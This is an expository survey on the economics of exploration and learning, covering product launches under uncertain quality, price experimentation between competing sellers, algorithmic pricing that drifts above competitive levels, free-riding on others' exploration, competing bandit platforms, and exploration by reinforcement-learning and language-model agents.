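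Consider a planner at a belief of 1/2 who gives the new product to a share x of the buyers. The average payoff is 4.5 + x − x². If she knew the product's quality she could get 4.9525 on average, so the shortfall is 0.4525 − x + x² per unit of time. Learning speeds up in proportion to x. A patient planner therefore minimises the shortfall per unit of information, which is

0.4525/x − 1 + x.

The minimum is at x = √0.4525, or 0.673. A planner who ignored the value of information would choose 0.5.

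The same method works at any belief. If quality were known, the efficient share would be 0.05 for a bad product and 0.95 for a good one, while competing sellers would end up with shares of 0.35 and 0.65. The shares under uncertainty satisfy

(efficient share)² = (1 − p) × 0.05² + p × 0.95²,

(equilibrium share)² = (1 − p) × 0.35² + p × 0.65².

| Belief p | Planner who ignores information | Planner | Sellers who ignore information | Equilibrium |
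|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 0.380 | 0.391 |
| 0.2 | 0.230 | 0.427 | 0.410 | 0.427 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.500 | 0.522 |
| 0.8 | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.590 | 0.602 |

The new product sells too much at beliefs below 0.2 and too little above. The excess sales at low beliefs have a different cause from the excessive exploration in the earlier model. Here the sellers respond too weakly to information rather than too strongly. At a belief of 0.1, the value of information raises the planner's share by 0.164 but the equilibrium share by only 0.011.

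The excess comes from ordinary price competition. If everyone knew that the new product was bad, the established firm would charge 1.3 and the entrant 0.7, and the low price would attract 35% of buyers when only 5% should use the product. The established firm could win some of them back only by cutting its price for all its other customers too. When the new product is good, the roles are reversed and it sells too little. With these tastes, information doesn't hurt buyers as a group. If the sellers ignored the future, we calculate that buyers' average surplus would rise from 3.750 at a belief of 1/2 to an average of 3.773 once they knew the truth.

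The belief at which the error changes sign depends on the gap between the new product's two possible qualities. When these lie equally far above and below the established product's quality, as they do here, that belief is 1/2 − g/(6t), where g is the gap and t is the strength of buyers' tastes (1 in this case). With a gap of 1.8, it is 0.2. If the gap were only 0.4, the new product would sell too much at any belief below 0.433.

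Bergemann and Välimäki summarise the result as too many sales early on and too few later. That describes a product that starts with a poor reputation and proves good. A product that starts at a belief of 1/2 sells too little from the beginning and, if it is bad, too much later.

### Why the established firm holds back

If the sellers ignored the future at a belief of 1/2, each would charge 1 and serve half the market. In equilibrium the established firm charges 1.044 and accepts a smaller share, 0.478, because only the entrant's sales produce information and the established firm wants that information too. Seller A was in the same position in the two-period example, where it would have lost by making the first sale at too low a price.

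Both firms gain from learning the truth because each earns more from a clear lead than it loses from falling equally far behind. Once the truth is known, each firm earns 0.545 on average, compared with 0.5 if they ignored the future.

| At a belief of 1/2 | Established firm | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if both ignore the future | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Revenue in equilibrium | 0.499 | 0.522 |
| Average revenue once the truth is known | 0.545 | 0.545 |
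| Remaining gain from information | 0.046 | 0.023 |

QuantEcon shows that the established firm's remaining gain is exactly twice the entrant's at every belief. Both would gain 0.045 by going from ignoring the future to knowing the truth. But the entrant has already received about half of this through the customers its rival gave up, while the established firm has sacrificed a little revenue to produce the information.

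The entrant keeps its price at 1. A lower price would generate more information, but its rival's higher price gives it an equally strong reason to charge more. The exact balance depends on linear tastes and the absence of discounting, so neither the balance nor the factor of 2 is likely to hold precisely in a real market. More generally, a firm may tolerate a new competitor to find out how dangerous that competitor is.

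### Why a good product spreads along an S-curve

Sales of successful new products often grow slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In this model, suppose the new product is good but the initial belief is only 0.03. Without the random noise in the public record, the entrant's share rises from 0.36 at the start to 0.44 after two units of time, 0.56 after four, 0.61 after six and 0.62 after eight. It eventually levels off at 0.65.

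The share grows slowly at first, when buyers are almost sure the product is bad, and at the end, when they are almost sure it is good, because good results barely change their minds in either case. A larger share produces information faster, but the same improvement in belief then attracts fewer extra buyers. These two effects cancel exactly. If p is the probability buyers assign to the product being good, the share therefore grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)², which is largest at p = 1/3.

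With noise, some good products get unlucky early results and stay near the bottom for a long time. This lowers the average share of good products after four units of time to 0.48, from 0.56 without noise. The average path is still S-shaped, but it grows fastest when the average belief is about 0.21.

The curve is fairly flat with these numbers. Bergemann and Välimäki drew a steeper one, with possible qualities of 2 and 6, which let the share range from 1/6 to 5/6. QuantEcon points out that these values break the assumption behind the efficiency comparison, because a planner who knew the quality would give everyone the same product. The S-curve doesn't depend on that assumption.

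### One seller of both products

A single seller of both goods would not run the wasteful trial in the two-buyer example. It could charge each buyer the full expected value of whatever she bought, so its profit would equal the total payoff, and the trial would reduce that profit by 0.12. The buyers would have no surplus in any case, so information couldn't hurt them.

Kakhbod, Lanzani and Xing (2021) prove a more general version of this result in *Heterogeneous Learning in Product Markets*. All the buyers in their model value the new product equally, but some write more informative reviews than others. A planner would begin with a "beta phase", in which only the most informative reviewers use the product, and would sell to everyone once the belief that the product is good had risen far enough. A monopolist does the same, even if it has to charge every buyer the same price for a given product.

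With two competing sellers, the beta phase starts at the right belief but ends at the wrong one. When a poor reviewer buys the new product, the price reflects the value of the information to her and to both sellers. It leaves out the value to the best reviewers, who already use the product and whose later surplus depends on what others learn about it. This omission doesn't matter at the start of the beta phase, because the product is so close to failing that slightly more information is worth nothing to the other buyers.

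It is less clear whether the wider launch comes too early or too late. The best reviewers lose from information, as buyers did in the two-period example, so ignoring their loss should make the launch too early. But in Kakhbod and colleagues' numerical example it is too late, and their proof shows only that the timing is wrong.

The inefficiency disappears if the poor reviewers reveal nothing, because selling to them then affects nobody else. It also disappears if a seller can compensate the best reviewers for how its other sales affect them, though Kakhbod and colleagues doubt that sellers could usually commit to such contracts.

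They also find that competition is efficient when all buyers are equally informative, which seems to contradict Bergemann and Välimäki's finding of excessive exploration. But they look only at the equilibrium that gives the sellers the highest profits, so identical buyers do not guarantee efficiency.

A monopolist can end exploration too early if its customers come to value the product differently. *Dynamic Pricing in the Presence of Social Learning* (Weng, 2010) finds this for a drug that may work for some patients and not for others. Suppose one patient has found that the drug works for her and would pay 1 for it, while a second is still unsure and would pay 0.4. If the seller must charge both the same price, it earns 0.8 by selling to both at 0.4 and 1 by selling only to the first, so it has a reason to price the second out before she has learned whether the drug suits her.

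If patients learn from harmful side effects instead, exploration is efficient. Those who suffer them stop buying, and the rest are all equally unsure, so one price suits them all. Exploration is also efficient if the drug works either for everyone or for no one.

### Buyers who can wait

Buyers in these models keep buying, so a monopolist can often take away any gain from others' experience by raising its price later. A buyer who needs only one unit, however, can wait for reviews. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and other people's reviews will reveal the product's value by the next period. If a buyer expects the price after good reviews to be 0.6, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.18. She will therefore pay at most 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32 today, although the product is worth 0.5 to her on average. If each unit costs 0.4 to make,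 the seller loses money on early sales.

Laiho and Salmi (2026), in *Coasian dynamics and endogenous learning*, prove that when buyers can wait and free-ride in this way, every Markov perfect equilibrium has too few sales, and those sales happen too slowly. Without learning, economists expect fast sales, because a monopolist who can't commit to future prices is tempted to keep cutting them to reach the remaining buyers. Buyers foresee these cuts, so the price drops almost at once and nearly everyone buys.

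A seller who can commit to future prices does better when buyers are learning. In the example, a seller who could promise to charge 1 after good reviews would make waiting worthless, so buyers would pay up to 0.5 today. Laiho and Salmi also find that the type of loss depends on the kind of news. If news comes as successes, too few people ever buy, because a lack of news makes everyone more pessimistic and sales can stop for good. If it comes as failures, a lack of news is encouraging, and people buy too late.

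Some delay is efficient, though. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) studies people deciding when to adopt a new technology they can't later give up. Even a planner would expand its use gradually, because each adoption provides information but gives up the chance to wait and learn more. In two examples in *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions* (Salmi, Laiho and Murto, 2019), a monopolist may produce a higher total payoff than a competitive market, because it takes into account what later buyers will learn from today's sales.

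## How do competing sellers learn demand from prices?

The sellers in the last two sections were uncertain about product quality. Here they are uncertain about demand, like Rothschild's monopolist, for whom each price was a bandit arm. A rival's prices make these arms much harder to evaluate.

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost nothing to make. A shop that charges z while its rival charges y sells

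10 − z + k(y − z)

units per period, where k measures how readily customers switch to the cheaper shop. If k = 1, the shop's revenue at two possible prices is as follows.

| Own price | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 28 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |

When a shop tries a price of 4, the result depends on what its rival charges that day, and the rival's price depends on what the rival has learned from its own trials. The shop also learns something about demand at 5 from a trial at 4. The arms are therefore neither independent nor frozen while idle, so the Gittins index doesn't apply.

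If both shops know k, a shop's best reply to a rival's price of y is (10 + ky)/(2 + 2k), and both charge 10/(2 + k) in equilibrium. This competitive price is 3.33 when k = 1. Their combined profit is highest when both charge 5, whatever k is.

### Learning from a price gap

Now suppose the shops know everything about demand except k. If both charge z, each sells 10 − z whatever k is, so they learn nothing about it. If one charges 0.2 less than the other, it attracts 0.4 extra sales when k is 2 and 1.6 when k is 8. Sales also vary randomly, so a wider price gap makes it easier to tell whether k is 2 or 8.

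Keller and Rady (2003) studied two competing firms learning about demand, with customers who sometimes see the products as close substitutes and sometimes as very different. When information is worth little to the firms, both charge the same price that myopic firms would. When it is worth more, they charge different prices to learn.

The example suggests why the first case has no price gap at all. Starting from equal prices, a shop that moves its price twice as far from the myopic level gives up four times as much profit. With random noise in sales, it also learns about four times as much. So if a large gap isn't worth the lost profit, a small one isn't either.

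Keller and Rady found that price gaps come and go in cycles. Once firms have learned how customers see the products, they have no reason to keep their prices apart. But customers' tastes may change over time, so the firms gradually become uncertain again, and eventually it becomes worthwhile to test demand by setting different prices.

Gaps are most likely when tastes change at a moderate rate. In the example, if k is equally likely to be 2 or 8, each shop earns 12.2 per period when neither knows k, and would earn 13.9 on average if both knew it. Learning k today is worth about 1.6 to each shop next period if k can't change. That value falls to 1.0 if k has a 10% chance of switching, and to zero if the chance is 50%. If k hardly ever changes, the information is valuable but the shops seldom need to renew it.

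Firms can earn more by correlating their prices, for instance by using a shared random signal to decide which charges more. If two firms each tossed their own coin to choose between a high and a low price, they would choose the same price half the time and learn nothing. With a shared signal, the firms charge different prices whenever they want to learn.

Keller and Rady found that this coordination need not hurt consumers if they are impatient enough. In the example, buyers gain while prices differ because some of them can switch to the cheaper shop. They lose later because the average price rises from 1.43 to 1.75 once the shops know k. Impatient buyers give more weight to the earlier gain.

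### When firms prefer not to know

Aghion, Espinosa and Jullien also studied firms that learn only when their prices differ. Mirman, Samuelson and Schlee (1991), in *Strategic Information Manipulation in Duopolies*, note that this work often assumes information is valuable and examines how firms will pursue it. In these models, firms do so by setting their prices further apart.

Harrington (1995), in *Experimentation and Learning in a Differentiated-Products Duopoly*, found that firms selling close substitutes set their prices further apart to learn more about how different their products are. Firms selling very different products set their prices closer together because they would rather not find out.

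The same contrast appears in the example.

| Equally likely values of k | Profit per shop if k is unknown | Average profit per shop if both know k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 8 | 12.2 | 13.9 |
| 0 or 1 | 24.0 | 23.6 |

In the second row, customers don't switch readily, and both shops charge 4 while they don't know k. If they learn that k is 0, they raise their prices to 5, but each earns only 1 more, because profit changes little near the price that maximises it. If they learn that k is 1, competition drives their prices down to 3.33 and each earns 1.8 less. Aghion and colleagues give a similar example of harmful information, in which firms compete in one state of demand and hardly affect each other in the other.

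A shop in either row could ignore the information if nobody else had it, but it can't stop its rival from acting on what both have learned. So a monopolist never changes its output to learn less, while Mirman and colleagues give examples in which duopolists do.

Competition can also change whether firms benefit from learning the demand curve. In one of Mirman and colleagues' examples, firms choose quantities and the market price is either 60 − 10Q or 27 − Q², where Q is total output. A monopolist should produce 3 in either case, so it doesn't benefit from knowing which curve is right. Two competitors do benefit, because each should produce 2 in the first case and about 1.84 in the second. If the second curve is 32 − Q² instead, each competitor should produce 2 in both cases, and only a monopolist benefits from knowing which curve is right.

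### Misleading a rival

When firms can see each other's prices or output, they can influence how much a rival learns about demand, but not whether the news is good or bad. If they can't see these, a firm can try to push its rival's beliefs in a particular direction, which economists call *signal-jamming*.

In Mirman, Samuelson and Urbano's *Duopoly Signal Jamming* (1992), two firms choose how much to produce and see market prices but not each other's output. If one firm secretly produces more, prices fall, and its rival may take this as a sign of weak demand and produce less in the next period. Both firms therefore overproduce if they are alike.

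A sensible rival expects the overproduction and allows for it, and so need not be misled. But a firm that stopped overproducing would make demand look stronger than it is, and its rival would produce more.

The distortion can also go the other way. If both firms are almost certain about demand for the second firm's product, the first may produce less than usual. A high price for its own product suggests that it faces strong demand and will soon produce a lot, which gives its rival a reason to produce less.

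Ropero (2014), in *Price Setting in a Differentiated-Product Duopoly with Asymmetric Information About Demand*, shows that firms can mislead rivals who see their prices but not their sales. Hotels, for example, have difficulty finding out one another's occupancy rates. In Ropero's model, one firm knows demand, and the other is unsure how strong demand is and how similar the products are.

Suppose the informed shop knows that k is 2, while its rival thinks k is 1 and charges 3. If the informed shop charges 4, the rival expects to sell 8 units but sells 9. The rival may conclude that demand is stronger than it thought and raise its price next period, which benefits the informed shop. If customers switched less readily than the rival believed, the informed shop could create the same impression by cutting its price. Ropero finds that when the rival is uncertain enough, the informed firm charges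 more than it would as a monopolist.

### Algorithms that ignore the rival

Sellers can also drive prices up without trying to influence each other. A simple pricing algorithm may record only the seller's own prices and sales, and treat the effect of the rival's price as random noise.

*Upper confidence bound*, or UCB, is a common bandit algorithm. It scores each price by its average revenue so far plus a bonus, which is larger for prices it has tried less often. It then charges the price with the highest score. Suppose both shops from the first example use UCB to choose between 4 and 5, and there is no noise.

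1. In the first round, shop A charges 4 and earns 28, while shop B charges 5 and earns 20.
2. In the second round, they try the other price. A earns 20 at a price of 5, and B earns 28 at a price of 4.
3. Both algorithms now have the same records, so they make the same choice in every later round. A price of 4 then always earns 24, and a price of 5 always earns 25.
4. As the first two rounds become a smaller part of the averages, 5 overtakes 4 in both records, and both shops end up charging it nearly all the time.

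If each algorithm had tested its prices against a rival equally likely to charge 4 or 5, a price of 4 would have averaged 26 and a price of 5 only 22.5. But because both algorithms test a high price at the same time, neither measures how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found that when price trials are informative relative to the noise in sales, competing sellers' pricing algorithms run correlated experiments and prices end up above the competitive level, sometimes as high as a joint monopoly would charge. When noise dominates, long-run prices are competitive.

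This involves no punishment, whereas the algorithms in Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) observe market prices and can learn to punish a rival for undercutting. In 36% of the simulations, they learned punishments severe enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable.

Randomness can keep sellers from trying the same prices at the same time, but a little may not be enough. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that when sellers use identical bandit algorithms, high prices always emerge if the algorithms are deterministic, sometimes emerge if their randomness fades over time, and never emerge if it persists. For instance, breaking ties at random in a UCB algorithm may not prevent high prices.

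Another safeguard is to rule out *dominated* prices, meaning prices that earn less than some alternative whatever the rival does. When the only available prices are 4 and 5, 5 is dominated, yet both UCB algorithms settle on it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that algorithms that avoid dominated prices don't end up pricing above the competitive level. No regret, a more familiar guarantee, requires only that no single fixed price would have earned more on average against the prices the rival actually charged. The same paper proves that algorithms with this guarantee can still sustain arbitrarily high prices.

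### Fitting the wrong demand curve

Many firms fit a demand curve to their past prices and sales instead of using a bandit algorithm. They charge the price that looks most profitable and update the curve as new sales come in. If the curve leaves out the rival's price and the two firms' prices change together, the firm's estimate of how its own price affects sales will be distorted.

With k = 1, a shop that raises its price by 1 loses 2 sales if its rival's price stays the same. But it gains 1 sale each time the rival's price rises by 1. If the rival's price tends to rise by 0.5 whenever the shop's rises by 1, the shop's data show a loss of only 1.5 sales. Customers then seem less sensitive to price than they are, so the shop charges too much. The table shows where two such shops could settle.

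| Average change in rival's price when own price rises by 1 | Apparent loss of sales | Price at which both settle | Revenue per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.86 | 20.4 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 24.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In 2015, Cooper and others constructed short price histories that led prices to settle below, at or above the competitive level. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) asked which outcome to expect when each firm first explores independently, posting random prices around its own average, and then stops exploring.

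Prices can rise above the competitive level even when firms explore independently. Suppose both shops explore in a narrow range around 3. Their data at first show the true loss of 2 sales, and the best reply to a price of 3 is 3.25, so both raise their prices. Because they do so together, their customers now seem less sensitive to price, and both raise their prices again. Baek and colleagues prove that firms starting below the competitive price end up at the monopoly price, here 5, if prices vary very little during exploration and enough time passes afterwards.

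If the shops explore around 4 instead, they end up at about 4. Both start to cut their prices, but because they cut together, customers seem less sensitive to price, and the shops soon have no reason to cut further. In general, firms that explore around any price between the competitive and monopoly levels stay close to that price, and firms that explore above the monopoly price come down to it.

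Prices can end up above the competitive level even when firms explore around different prices. This happens whenever the firms' best replies to one another's average exploration prices would be for all of them to charge more or all of them to charge less. Averages of 2.5 and 3 meet this condition because both shops would want to charge more, but with averages of 2 and 4, one would want to charge more and the other less. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of averages meet the condition. Two firms that start from any other pair end up at prices that meet it or lie on its boundary, so a second round of exploration around those prices can push them above the competitive level.

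Baek and colleagues also simulated this kind of pricing with demand estimates from the rental market in Greater Boston. Simulated rents quickly rose above the competitive benchmark under a wide range of assumptions. But the simulations use observed rents as that benchmark, so they indicate what such software could do, not what it has already done to rents in Boston.

### What happens if sellers keep exploring?

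The firms in Baek and colleagues' model explore only at the start. In Wu and Zeevi's *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), sellers add a random change to their prices in every period. If these changes stay large enough, sellers who ignore their rivals' prices converge to the competitive price. Each seller's independent changes eventually dominate its data, so its fitted demand curve shows the true effect of raising only its own price.

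If the random changes shrink over time, prices may settle at many different levels. Wu and Zeevi simulated two sellers for 10,000 periods, using a rate of exploration that would be nearly ideal for a monopolist. Prices ended up near the competitive level in one run, near the collusive level in another and between the two in a third. A seller with a rival therefore has to explore more than a monopolist to learn its demand reliably.

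Other recent work also points to correlation as the cause of high prices. Baek and colleagues report that two 2026 papers, by Light and Wang and by Yang and others, found that prices were competitive when sellers kept making independent changes, and were higher only if the sellers' experiments were correlated or they imitated each other's prices. Lin and Sarıtaç (2025) found that high prices can also arise when one firm's algorithm responds faster than the other's.

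Wu and Zeevi also ask whether sellers would choose to ignore rivals' prices. They compare sellers' long-run revenue with their revenue at the competitive equilibrium.

| Seller 1 / seller 2 | Seller 1's revenue | Seller 2's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both ignore the rival's price | Below competitive | Below competitive |
| Seller 1 includes it, seller 2 ignores it | Competitive | Below competitive |
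| Both include it | Competitive | Competitive |

Sellers who ignore their rival's price when estimating demand earn less because they have to keep varying their own prices to learn. Each seller earns more by including the rival's price, whatever the rival does, so both include it and prices are competitive.

This conclusion depends on the first row, where both sellers keep exploring. If the two shops in the example stopped exploring and settled at 5, as Baek and colleagues' results allow, each would earn 25, compared with 22.2 at the competitive price. Neither would gain in the long run by switching to software that returned prices to the competitive level.

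Wu and Zeevi argue that such sellers have a reason to keep exploring, because the one whose prices vary most gets the most accurate estimate of its own demand, and its rival then has to explore more to catch up. But they judge each seller against the best reply to its rival's actual prices. By that standard, a shop earning 25 at a price of 5 does badly because it could earn 28.1 by charging 3.75 while its rival stayed at 5. A seller that cares about total profit and expects its rival to respond may prefer to keep its price at 5.

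## What happens when competing explorers are learning algorithms?

The shop owners in earlier sections weigh each trial using a belief and a discount factor. Much exploration software uses neither and is designed to keep *regret* low, meaning the expected shortfall compared with always using the best arm.

UCB, which appeared earlier as a pricing algorithm, is a standard way to keep regret low. Its score for an arm in round t is

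average reward so far + √(α ln(t + 1) / 2n),

where n is the number of times it has used that arm and α sets the size of the bonus for rarely used arms. Suppose one arm pays 0.7 on average, another pays 0.5, and α is 2. If the recorded averages match these figures, the rule uses the worse arm about 84 times in the first thousand rounds and 333 times in the first million. Its regret is therefore about 17 after a thousand rounds and 67 after a million.

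UCB never stops trying any arm, whereas an explorer who follows the Gittins index may abandon the better one forever. With no discounting and no fixed end, even a small chance of having missed the better arm eventually justifies another trial. UCB also needs no initial belief. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of time whatever the arms are like, while the index is best on average over the arms the explorer considered possible.

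### Watching an algorithm explore

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, showed that a free rider can avoid nearly all exploration by watching someone who runs a rule like UCB. A lone explorer's regret must grow at least logarithmically if her rule is to do well whatever the arms are like, but the free rider's regret can stay below a fixed bound.

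If she sees only the other player's choices, she can use the arm he has used most often. This works if his total reward is very unlikely to fall short of the best arm's by more than a small fraction of the number of rounds played. UCB meets this condition when α is above 1/2.

If she also sees his results, she can divide time into blocks that double in length. At the start of each block, she checks whether he has tried every arm often enough, runs any missing trials herself and then uses the arm with the best record. The required number of trials grows with the logarithm of time and depends on the gap between the best two arms, so she needs some idea of that gap, whereas a player who only copies does not.

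The simulations used ten arms with success probabilities of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9. A free rider copied the arm that a UCB player had used most, and its regret, averaged over 100 runs, eventually levelled off.

Copying can fail if the other player is erratic. Jung and colleagues describe one who runs UCB in blocks that triple in length, but occasionally spends a whole block on the arm that looks worst. The chance of this falls by two thirds with each block, so her own regret still grows only logarithmically. But when it happens, the bad arm becomes her most-used one and the copier switches to it, which a free rider who saw her results would not do. The copier's expected loss is about the same in every block, so his regret also keeps growing. The paper puts his loss at a fixed share of all rounds, but its calculation leaves out the shrinking chance that she plays the bad arm for a whole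 block.

Free-riding is also harder when tastes differ. Suppose a restaurant disappoints a diner two times out of three. Someone watching her should avoid it if he shares her tastes, but eat there if his are the opposite. If he doesn't know her tastes, he learns nothing from her visits and has to explore for himself. Jung and colleagues prove that he may still have to explore if he knows her tastes but can't see how much she enjoyed her meals. If he knows both, and his tastes are a weighted combination of other diners' tastes, he can again keep his regret bounded.

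These results show how tempting free-riding is, but they don't describe an equilibrium, because the explorers never react. If everyone free-rode, no one would produce useful information to copy.

Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, designed a way for explorers to prevent this by controlling who gets their results. In each round, members of a group reveal which arms they used, then exchange results only with those who followed the group's plan. Anyone who shirks has to explore alone from then on, and members leave once the group offers them no more than they could earn alone. Following these rules is a Nash equilibrium. If the plan is based on UCB, each member's regret is roughly a lone explorer's regret divided by the number of members.

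In Hörner and colleagues' game, results are public, so the players can punish a shirker only by giving up exploration themselves. Here the others can keep exploring without her, so they lose much less by punishing her. But this works only if members can prove which arms they used and what they earned, and if outsiders can't see the results.

### Competing for users

Online platforms often already have private data. A search engine doesn't normally see which results its rival's users liked, so it learns only from the users who choose it. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) combines earlier theory by Mansour, Slivkins and Wu with simulations of this situation.

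In their model, two firms face the same bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time and each chooses a firm, which picks an arm for her and sees whether it succeeds. The firms compete on quality, not price, and each wants as many users as possible. Before the first user arrives, each firm commits to an algorithm that does not react to the other firm.

In the theoretical version, users know both algorithms and their own place in the queue, but see no past results. If every user picks the firm with the higher expected reward, then in the only equilibrium both firms use a *greedy* algorithm, which makes the myopic choice every time.

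Suppose arm A has an expected success rate of 0.6 and arm B 0.5. If one firm plans to try B on its first user, that user goes to its greedy rival, which offers A. The exploring firm has then learned nothing, so it can still offer the next user only 0.5. Its rival offers at least 0.6 on average, so the exploring firm never gets a user.

Each firm avoids exploration because it would drive away the users the firm needs to learn from. This isn't free-riding, since neither firm learns anything from the other. In Bergemann and Välimäki's model with a single buyer, a seller could cut its price to keep her, but these firms don't set prices.

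The result changes if a few users choose at random. An exploring firm then gets some data regardless of its reputation. If its algorithm is much better, it eventually wins all the users who compare the firms. But a rival can beat any non-greedy algorithm by using a copy of it that makes some greedy choices, so there is often no equilibrium in which each firm settles on one algorithm.

If users respond gradually to differences in quality, a smaller advantage is enough for the better algorithm to attract more than half of them. If they all chose at random, quality would not affect market share and neither firm would have a reason to improve its algorithm. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to adopt better algorithms at intermediate levels of competition.

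### How much does exploration cost a firm?

In the simulations, users choose the firm whose last 100 users had the better average result. Each market has ten arms and 2,000 users, and Aridor and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of arms of each type. One firm uses the greedy algorithm, and the other uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible success rate for each arm from its current belief and uses the arm with the highest draw. The table shows the average market share of the firm using Thompson sampling.

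| Users each firm serves before competition starts | One arm at 0.7, the rest at 0.5 | Arms spread evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | Many very good and very bad arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 44% | 31% |
| 250 | 62% | 52% | 72% |
| 500 | 65% | 58% | 75% |

Thompson sampling does better than the greedy algorithm in the long run, but in the last two columns its early exploration gives it a worse reputation at first. If it has little time to learn before competition starts, its reputation may never recover. In at least half of the runs behind the 31% figure, all 2,000 users chose the same firm. In the first column, no arm is bad enough for exploration to do much harm.

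The algorithm with the better average reputation doesn't always win more users. A third algorithm, which chooses an arm at random 5% of the time and is otherwise greedy, has a better average reputation than the greedy one in the long run. Yet when there are many very good and very bad arms, the greedy firm wins 56% of the market against it, even if each has served 500 users beforehand. A greedy firm tends either to find the best arm and do slightly better than its rival, or to get stuck on another and do much worse. Users respond only to which firm is ahead, not by how much, so a firm that is often slightly ahead can win most of the market even if it sometimes does much worse.

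Users who choose at random help the better algorithm, but slowly. In the market with many very good and very bad arms, if 10% of users choose at random, Thompson sampling's share rises to 43% after 2,000 users, 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000. Without random users, its share stays at about 30%.

### A head start in data

A firm that enters the market first can explore without losing users to a rival. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm a head start of 200 users and found that Thompson sampling was then its best choice, whatever algorithm the later entrant used.

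The head start gives the first firm both data and an established reputation. To separate the two, Aridor and colleagues ran simulations in which either the firm's algorithm discarded the early data or users ignored the early results. The table shows the market share of a greedy entrant facing a firm that uses Thompson sampling, again with many very good and very bad arms.

| What the first firm keeps from its head start | Entrant's share |
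|---|---|
| No head start | 69% |
| Reputation only | 34% |
| Data only | 15% |
| Both | 12% |

Data are therefore the larger barrier to entry here, but this depends on how well the first firm used its time alone. When the first firm was also greedy, the entrant's share was 30% instead of 12%, and the first firm's data and reputation were about equally valuable.

Users did better with this unequal start than when both firms entered together, because the leading firm had explored. They did nearly as well as with a single firm that used Thompson sampling. Adding more greedy firms made users slightly worse off. But the model leaves out the prices that a dominant firm might later charge.

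### Users who learn from ratings

A website may leave exploration to its users by publishing every rating and letting each visitor choose. If visitors care only about their own visit, together they act like a greedy algorithm. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) calls this process *bandit social learning*. It differs from herding in that visitors see all the results so far. They still have no reason to choose an option just to learn more about it.

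Suppose a familiar option succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 70% of the time. Visitors initially consider every success rate for the new option equally likely, and try it as long as it looks at least as good as the familiar one. They permanently abandon it as soon as its failures outnumber its successes, which we calculate happens with probability 3/7, or 43%. If the site first collects ten ratings of the new option, the probability falls to 11%.

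*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even with many initial ratings, and when people are slightly optimistic or pessimistic. They also occur among people who update their beliefs correctly. UCB avoids them because its bonus for an arm keeps growing until the algorithm tries that arm again.

### Agents that learn to free-ride

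Algorithms can learn to free-ride without being programmed to. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns more reward. The agents had to carry onions to a pot in a simple simulated kitchen. They shared a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, but each agent lost 0.2 for every move it made. In all 30 training runs with a standard algorithm, one agent learned to avoid moving and left the work to its partner. Two agents that had learned to do this performed badly when they were later paired with each other.

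Qu and colleagues removed the free-riding by training each agent against a simulated adversary that could make its partner behave somewhat worse than usual. This made relying on the partner risky, so both agents learned to work. The experiment tested free-riding on effort rather than on information, so it doesn't show whether the same training would increase exploration.

Few experiments have directly tested how language-model agents explore when they can learn from one another. These models often explore too little even when they have nobody to free-ride on, which complicates such tests. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), they tend to stick with whatever has worked so far in bandit problems. Training improved their results, but largely by making them better at exploiting what they already knew. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model repeatedly chose which of two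 other agents should do a task. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one. The UCB algorithm mostly chose the better agent but occasionally tried the other.

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) gave ten copies of a small model a choice between a safe arm with a reward of 10 and an unknown arm with a reward of 16 after costs. They varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see, and ran each setting 12 times. The group's discounted total over 20 rounds rose from 1,823 when agents saw no individual choices to 2,031 when they saw all of them. We calculate that the total would have been 2,053 if every agent had always chosen the unknown arm.

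Seeing more therefore helped, but this is a weak test of free-riding. A single trial revealed the unknown arm's exact reward, and all the agents were told the best reward found so far, whether or not they could see one another's choices. In another game, where agents contributed to a shared fund, seeing everyone's choices lowered the group's total from 9,299 to 5,514 because the agents copied low contributions.

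*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) used a harder problem, in which ten agents, each rewarded only for its own results, played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. In some groups, an agent could look at another's last choice and reward before choosing, but looking used part of a fixed text allowance that it also needed to make its own choice. A version of UCB adapted to learn from others earned about 0.26 more per round than ordinary UCB, so the information was useful.

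Three language models failed to gain as much from it.

| Model | Change in total reward when agents could see others | Change in reward per unit of text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

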